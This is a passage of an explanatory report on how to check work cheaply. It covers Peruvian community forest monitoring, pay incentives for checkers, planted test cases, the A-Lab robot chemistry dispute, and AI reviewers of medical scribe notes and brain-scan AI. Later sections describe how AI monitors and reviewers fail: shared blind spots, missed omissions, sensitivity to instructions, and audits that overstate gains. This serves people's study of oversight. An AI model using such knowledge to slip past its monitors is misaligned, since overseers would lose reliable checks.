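Another approach is to pay people who have their own reasons to want the truth. Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen (2021), in *Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring*, tested this in 76 Indigenous communities in the Peruvian Amazon, where outsiders do most of the forest clearing. They randomly assigned 39 to a monitoring programme and 37 to continue as before. Each community in the programme chose three monitors, who received training, monthly satellite alerts and pay for a monthly patrol. The monitors reported what they found to the community, which decided whether to confront the people responsible or call the authorities.

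| Period | Change in forest loss per community | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First year | −8.4 hectares | −19.4 to +2.6 |
| Second year | −3.3 hectares | −13.6 to +7.0 |
| First year, more threatened half | −22.0 hectares | −46.3 to +2.3 |

The first-year estimate is 52% of the average loss in the other communities, but all three intervals include zero, so the programme may have had no effect. If it had none, chance alone would produce a first-year reduction at least this large about 6% of the time. Slough and colleagues suggest that the second-year estimate was smaller partly because a government campaign against coca growing reduced clearing in communities without the programme.

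Five trials similar to the Peruvian one strengthen the case for community monitoring. Purohit's *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management Across Contexts* summarizes all six, which covered forests and water in 747 communities. On average, monitoring reduced the use or pollution of these resources by a modest but statistically significant amount, though less than in the Peruvian trial.

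Rainforest Foundation US, the charity that designed and ran the Peruvian programme, presents the result as much more certain than it is. Its *Rainforest Alert* describes the programme as "now scientifically proven" and states that it can halve deforestation. Its press release, *Indigenous communities in the Peruvian Amazon equipped with remote sensing technology* (2021), gives reductions of 52% in the first year and 21% in the second, and its page *Proven Impact* says the study "verifies" the method. The percentages match the study's estimates, but the study describes the evidence as suggestive. A charity that raises money for a programme gains from leaving out the uncertainty, much as a company gains from a weak test of its product.

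### When paid patrols replace unpaid ones

The programme's paid patrols also seem to have partly replaced unpaid ones. People in the monitored communities were less willing to contribute money for patrols, and fewer relied on community patrols or meetings for information about the forest. The share who named the monitors as the authority responsible for the forest rose by 22.5 percentage points.

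This may be an improvement. Everyone benefits from a volunteer patrol whether or not they join it, so many people leave the work to others. Slough and colleagues compare the monitors to public officials who take over a job that volunteers had struggled to organize. But the volunteers may not return if the money runs out, and the study can't show whether they would because it followed the communities only while the programme was running. Volunteers don't pull back everywhere, either. Purohit reports that monitoring made people in Liberia more willing to help protect the forest.

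### What to pay for

Paying per case rewards speed. If a platform pays moderators $0.20 per post, a moderator who spends 30 seconds on each post earns $24 an hour, while one who spends 10 seconds earns $72.

Paying checkers for each error they find encourages them to report errors that don't exist and to avoid cases that are probably fine. For example, inspectors paid for each forest clearing they find would have little reason to visit sites the AI hadn't flagged, even though those visits matter most for estimating the total amount of clearing.

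The software project cURL had a version of this problem. It paid outsiders for valid reports of security flaws, but an invalid report cost the sender almost nothing. Suppose a report costs $1 to write with AI and has a 1% chance of earning $500. The sender makes an average profit of $4 per report, while the maintainers have to read about 100 reports to find one real flaw. A $10 deposit, refunded only for valid reports, would turn that profit into an average loss of about $6, but it would also deter honest people who weren't sure they had found a flaw. Cao reports that cURL's maintainer considered dropping the rewards, and the project stopped paying them in early 2026.

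The Peruvian programme paid for one patrol a month, however many clearings the monitors reported, so they had no financial reason to invent any. Reports per community doubled during the first year even though the monitors didn't walk farther or patrol more often, probably because they learned where to look. The researchers judged the programme by satellite data rather than by these reports, so monitors couldn't make it look successful by reporting less.

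Gujarat's bonus paid auditors directly for accuracy, which requires a second measurement to compare with theirs. The bonus also depended on how auditors ranked against each other, so a quarter of them would get the lowest rate even if all were honest and careful.

### Planting cases with known answers

A cheaper way to test checkers is to slip in cases whose answers the employer already knows. Airport security software, for example, adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags to see whether the screeners notice. Similarly, a hospital could plant errors in some AI-drafted reports, as long as it removed them before the reports reached patients' records.

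Suppose a careful reviewer catches 90% of errors, while a careless one reads only half of the reports and so catches 45%. With five planted errors, the careful reviewer has a 41% chance of missing at least one, so punishing a single miss would be unfair. With 20 planted errors and a pass mark of 14 caught, only about 0.2% of careful reviewers would fail and about 2% of careless ones would pass.

Planting only errors would reward a reviewer who rejects everything, so the employer also needs to include reports it knows are correct. The planted cases also have to look like real ones, or reviewers could recognize them and check only those carefully.

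Planting a case is harder in the physical world, because nobody should clear forest just to test a monitor. But a programme could send a monitor a false alert for a place where staff have recently seen standing trees. If the monitor reports a clearing there, they probably didn't go. Each test like this sends an honest monitor on a wasted trip.

Duflo and colleagues discuss a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman in which an employer secretly alters the thing a checker is supposed to measure, then sees whether the checker reports the change. They consider repeat measurements a good substitute in Gujarat, because pollution changes unpredictably and an auditor who stays in the office can't guess the reading.

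### Who pays to repeat a result?

None of these methods helps if nobody orders a check. Suppose repeating an experiment costs $10,000 and the answer would save each of 50 laboratories $1,000 in wasted work. The repeat is worth $50,000 in total, but no single laboratory would pay for it.

Researchers' career incentives make this worse, because journals and hiring committees tend to prefer new findings. A scientist who spends a year confirming someone else's result may get little credit for it. Reviewing papers earns even less credit, and most journals don't pay for it. Cao cites an estimate that peer reviewers worked more than 100 million hours in 2020.

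Cao describes hundreds of papers that tested the same links between a possible cause and a health outcome in the same US health survey. This kind of duplication rose seventeen-fold between 2022 and 2024, as AI writing tools spread. The papers add to researchers' publication lists, but they don't replicate each other's findings. They reuse the same data, so any flaw in the survey affects all of them, and a replication would need new patients.

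One remedy is for a journal to commit to publishing a replication once reviewers approve the plan, before anyone knows the result. The cancer biology project used this format, called a Registered Report. It removes the risk that a year's work will go unpublished, but somebody still has to pay for the experiments.

Funders can also pay for the repeats at the same time as the original, as they did for the six community monitoring trials. The UK's Department for International Development gave each project between $150,000 and $250,000, according to *Round III*, a page from EGAP, the research network that coordinated the trials. The teams agreed on a common design before they knew any results. The Peruvian researchers could publish their own trial as new work and also contribute to the joint analysis, so they got credit for a replication without giving up a year of original research.

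## Can machines take over the checking?

Checking would cost less if a robot could repeat an experiment overnight or a second AI system could review a million decisions. Pinterest already has a language model label its sampled posts, and UNEP uses satellite images instead of a second visit to confirm that a leak has stopped. Robot laboratories, which produce new observations, and AI reviewers, which reread existing evidence, could take over much more of the work.

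### Laboratories that run overnight

Robots can mix, heat, treat and photograph samples for days with little help. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes several laboratories doing this in 2026.

| Laboratory | Field | Reported speed or cost |
|---|---|---|
| A-Lab, Berkeley | Inorganic powders, such as battery materials | About 100 times as fast as a human researcher |
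| Recursion, Salt Lake City | Images of treated cells, for finding drugs | Up to 2.2 million experiments a week |
| Ginkgo Bioworks system at a US national laboratory | Biology | $47 million |
| Innovative Genomics Institute | Gut microbes of cattle | $1 million, with one engineer and one microbiologist |

People still decide what to test, and they have to step in when the robots get stuck. At the A-Lab, the robots can't always recover when a rack jams or an ingredient runs out, so a graduate student gets a message, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem from bed.

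Automation makes a test cheap only if there are many similar tests to run. Suppose a $1 million system lasts five years and needs two employees who each cost $150,000 a year. It costs $500,000 a year before materials, which is $50 per test at 10,000 tests a year but $500 per test at 1,000. Repeating a single unusual experiment may cost more with robots than without them, because someone has to program the steps first.

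Robots also don't speed up chemical reactions or cell growth. The A-Lab held its samples at high temperature for four hours, which was often too short. In its first big test, slow reactions hindered 11 of the 17 compounds it failed to make. Researchers then reground some samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, which produced two of the missing compounds. Living cells can take much longer. If they divide once a day, growing a thousand times as many takes ten days.

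Experiments that don't need living cells can avoid the wait. Scientific American reports that an OpenAI agent used Ginkgo's robots to run more than 36,000 reactions that make protein without growing cells, and cut the cost of producing it by 40% compared with a published benchmark. Such experiments can't show whether a drug works in a patient.

### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

The A-Lab's first big test also shows what can go wrong after the robots finish. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Computer calculations had predicted that the targets would be stable, as they had for the 381,000 crystals from GNoME.

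The A-Lab's software chose recipes similar to published ones. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and measured each product by X-ray diffraction, in which X-rays scatter off the atoms and form a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. Other software worked out from the pattern which compounds were present. If the target compound seemed to make up more than half of the product, the attempt counted as a success. Otherwise the A-Lab tried another recipe, if any were left.

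Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the products, which numbered 43 after people helped to make two more. They concluded that none was new, because the A-Lab had misidentified most of them and the others were already known.

Many of the errors had the same cause. In the predicted structures, each element had its own positions in the crystal, but in real crystals two elements often share positions at random. Leeman and colleagues think that about two-thirds of the products were probably known, disordered compounds. X-ray diffraction can't always distinguish the ordered and disordered versions, especially if the two elements have similar numbers of electrons. A good match with the target's pattern is therefore weak evidence that the target was made. A chemist also has to ask whether known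 compounds, or a mixture of them, would explain the pattern just as well.

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, had replied to an early online version of this criticism in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, he posted more data to support the results but agreed that "a human can perform a higher-quality refinement", meaning a better fit between a crystal model and the measured pattern. Chemistry World reports elsewhere that he also said in the reply that "a human in the loop is still required".

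In 2026 the team published an *Author Correction*. After re-analysing the patterns by hand, it confirmed 36 of 40 successes and found the other 4 inconclusive. It dropped one more compound that had been in the software's training data by mistake. It also explained that by "new" it had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

The correction and the critique still disagree, partly because they count differently. The corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of the target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues treat it as an already known compound. Making 36 of 57 targets is a good result if the test is whether the A-Lab can make roughly what it sets out to make. The lab may still have made no new materials, and the correction doesn't argue otherwise.

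The disputed results came from interpreting the measurements rather than from handling the powders. The software could easily repeat errors in the predictions, because it simulated each target's X-ray pattern from the same kind of computed, ordered structure. More robots would only have produced doubtful identifications faster. Those identifications also affect later experiments, because the A-Lab skips recipes based on the reactions it has recorded.

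### Searching 565 medical notes for errors

An AI reviewer only interprets, so its mistakes matter even more. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, used AI models to look for errors made by three commercial AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. The scribes produced 565 notes from 142 recorded or scripted consultations, none with real patients.

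One model searched each note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them as important enough to consider. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of these, and a third decided when they disagreed. Only 618 remained, but 31.3% of the notes contained at least one. The model calls cost about $530, or less than a dollar per note.

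Some of the errors could be dangerous. One note replaced a patient's ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Two of the products described physical examinations that couldn't have happened, because the consultations were by telephone. The invented identities and dates might not occur in a real clinic, where a scribe may have the patient's record. Without them, the rate falls to 24.8%.

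Clinicians checked a small sample without knowing which errors the models had accepted. A doctor who co-wrote the study judged 20 of 21 accepted errors genuine, and an independent clinician judged all 12 in a separate sample genuine. But they also judged all 13 rejected errors they saw genuine. The models may have been too strict, or clinicians may tend to agree when someone points out an error. Because the clinicians judged 45 of 46 items genuine, their answers don't show which explanation is right.

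The error rate also depends heavily on the reviewer's instructions. Fox and colleagues gave one model the same 1,295 possible errors under two sets of instructions. When told to refute whatever it defensibly could, the model accepted 9% of the possible errors, and 28% of the notes counted as having an error. When told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, it accepted 79%, and 97% of the notes counted as having an error. The team works for a company that builds AI evaluation tools, so it has an interest in showing that scribes need evaluation, but it has published its instructions so others can repeat the count.

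### 6.2% or 24.4%?

Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study by a scribe company in which people and software reviewed the same AI-written notes. Clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2% of the notes, and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%.

Out of 1,000 notes, the clinicians would find errors in 62 and the automated reviewer in 244. If the clinicians are right, the automated reviewer wrongly flagged at least 182 of the 938 clean notes, or about one in five. If the automated reviewer is right, the clinicians missed at least 182 of the 244 notes with errors, or about three in four.

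Researchers could test both reviewers on notes containing planted errors, mixed with notes that several experts had confirmed line by line against the recording. Experts could also judge a random sample of the disputed notes. If the automated reviewer also flagged all 62 notes that the clinicians flagged, and half of the other 182 were wrong, the true rate would be at least 15%. The experts would also need to read some notes that neither reviewer flagged, to find errors both had missed.

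The clinicians' 6.2% is probably too low, because a plausible sentence in a long note is easy to overlook, and the clinicians in the census accepted almost every error once they saw it. The 24.4% may be wrong too. Fox and colleagues cite another study in which ten clinicians agreed only modestly about whether flagged errors were genuine. A wrong dose is an error under any reasonable standard, but clinicians can disagree about whether a note should have mentioned a minor symptom, so the rate of errors like that depends on the standard chosen.

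The automated figure could be too low, because AI reviewers are bad at noticing omissions. In a companion study, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took accurate notes and made a flawed copy of each by removing, adding or altering a fact. They then measured how often an AI reviewer gave the flawed copy a lower score than the original. Guessing would give 50%. Eight versions of the reviewer reached 79% to 94% on copies with an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% on copies with a fact removed. In three earlier audits by people, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors.

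Fox and colleagues improved the results by having the reviewer list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two versions still caught only 37% of the notes with an omission, and it wrongly flagged about 6% of the complete ones.

### When five models make the same mistake

Adding more AI reviewers doesn't help much if they all miss the same things. Fox and colleagues had reviewers vote, for example, but voting didn't make the reviewers reliable at finding omissions.

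*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for a commercial product that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. The researchers trained five models to do the same job and compared their answers with the product's. If the models disagree with the product, the radiologist knows to be more careful. A hospital can use this method without knowing how the product works.

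| | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with it | 1,479 scans | 138 scans |
| At least one disagreed | 848 scans | 454 scans |

Disagreement was a useful warning. The product was wrong about 35% of the scans on which at least one model disagreed and 9% of the rest. A radiologist who looked carefully at all 1,302 disputed scans could correct up to 454 of the product's 592 errors, but the monitor gave no warning about the other 138.

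If the models made mistakes independently, unanimous mistakes would be very rare. The product was wrong about 20% of the scans. Even if each monitoring model were wrong twice as often, or about 40% of the time, the chance that all five were wrong about the same scan would be about 1% (0.4⁵). All five would then be wrong on about 6 of the product's 592 errors, instead of the actual 138.

Most of those 138 scans showed either a very faint bleed or something that looked like one, so they were hard for every model. Models can also share errors because their training data is similar. For example, if the radiologists who labelled the training scans often missed small bleeds near the skull, models trained on those labels would learn to miss them too, and would all label such scans clear with high confidence.

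A second opinion is therefore most valuable when the second checker has different weaknesses from the first. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other planted errors. A doctor might notice a missing symptom that several AI reviewers overlooked, and the AI reviewers might catch a wrong date that the doctor missed.

Where bleeds are rare, the monitor can create more work than it saves. Fang and colleagues found that if 5% of scans showed bleeding, rechecking the scans the product had marked as clear would raise accuracy by only 0.4%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) suggests that policymakers consider requiring vendors to provide monitoring after a product goes into use. A hospital with such a monitor would still need people to check a random sample of the scans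 on which every model agreed.

### Correcting for an imperfect checker

A hospital can still get a good estimate from an imperfect checker if it knows how often the checker is wrong. Suppose an AI reviewer flags 10% of a system's diagnoses as wrong. It catches 90% of the wrong diagnoses, and its specificity is 95%. The formula given for Pinterest's labeller also works here:

true error rate = (0.10 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 5.9%

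Among 1,000 diagnoses, about 59 are wrong. The reviewer flags 53 of those and 47 of the 941 correct ones, so nearly half of its flags are false alarms.

As with Pinterest's labeller, false alarms matter most, so the answer depends heavily on the specificity.

| Specificity | True error rate if the reviewer flags 10% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0% |
| 93% | 3.6% |
| 95% | 5.9% |
| 97% | 8.0% |
| 99% | 10.1% |

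The hospital therefore has to measure specificity precisely, which takes human checks. If people confirm 100 correct diagnoses and find that the reviewer flagged 5 of them, the specificity could be anywhere from 89% to 98%, and so the true error rate could be anywhere from zero to almost 10%. With 1,000 correct diagnoses and 50 flags, the range narrows to about 4% to 7%.

This correction can mislead when the reviewer and the system make the same errors. Suppose the reviewer catches 90% of planted errors but only half of the system's real ones, because both find the same cases hard. The true error rate is then 0.05 ÷ 0.45, or 11%, almost twice the corrected figure. The hospital should measure the reviewer's sensitivity on the system's own mistakes, including ones that people found in a random sample.

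Human checkers also make mistakes, which can make an AI system's score too low or too high. If the system is always right but the people scoring it mislabel 5% of cases, it will appear wrong 5% of the time. If it has learned their mistakes from its training labels, it will be wrong about those cases but get a perfect score. Medical notes written by clinicians are a common reference standard for AI scribes. When Fox and colleagues compared 98 such notes with transcripts of the consultations, every note had at least one significant discrepancy, and the average was more than seven.

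### What an AI critic can and can't settle

AI can also help people check instead of replacing them. In *critique*, a model points out possible flaws in an answer. In *debate*, two models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Both methods rely on the fact that judging a specific objection is usually easier than thinking of it.

Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with questions about stories that the human judges hadn't read. Two models that had read the story argued for different answers and could quote passages from it. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. The decisive evidence was already in the story, and the debaters pointed the judges to it.

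The omission study provides a medical example from 2026. One version of the fact-by-fact reviewer names the fact it flags as missing. This version disagreed with the best ordinary AI reviewer on ten notes, and a doctor who didn't know which reviewer had reached which conclusion agreed with it every time. The doctor was one of the study's authors and ten notes is a small sample, but the result makes sense. A doctor can quickly check whether a note mentions a penicillin allergy, but has to go through the whole consultation to check that the note mentions everything important.

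The A-Lab dispute shows how far a good critic can get by rereading evidence. Leeman and colleagues asked whether known compounds could explain the A-Lab's own X-ray patterns. The A-Lab team's later re-analysis by hand left four compounds unresolved because their patterns were too similar to those of other compounds. An AI critic could point this out and suggest another kind of measurement, but someone would still have to carry out that measurement.

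The same limit applies in medicine. In one chest-pain consultation from the census, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible. The scribe wrote that the patient was allergic to aspirin, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. A critic can notice that the recording doesn't support this claim, but debate can't recover what the patient said, so somebody has to ask again. If both models in a debate accept the false allergy, the debate won't expose it.

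### Keeping audit cases out of training

Once people have found an AI system's errors, its developer will want to train the system on them. This is a good use of expensive checks, but the developer can then no longer use those cases to test how well the system handles new ones, as with the maize map. The A-Lab team removed one compound from its results for the same reason.

Using the same AI reviewer for training and auditing can make the audit overstate improvement, even on new cases. Suppose 1,000 notes contain 100 invented details and 100 omissions, and the reviewer finds 90 of the invented details and 10 of the omissions. The developer trains the scribe on these findings. In 1,000 new notes, the scribe invents 80% fewer details but leaves out as much as before. The reviewer now finds 18 invented details and 10 omissions, so the number of errors it finds falls by 72%. The actual number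 falls by only 40%, from 200 to 120.

Before Fox and colleagues used software to improve their AI reviewer's instructions, they set aside 47 of the 112 consultations in their test set, and they used only those to measure the final result. A hospital could similarly send the developer the errors from its targeted checks and keep its random checks for the audit. If it later gave the developer the random cases too, it would need to draw and check a new sample before the next audit.
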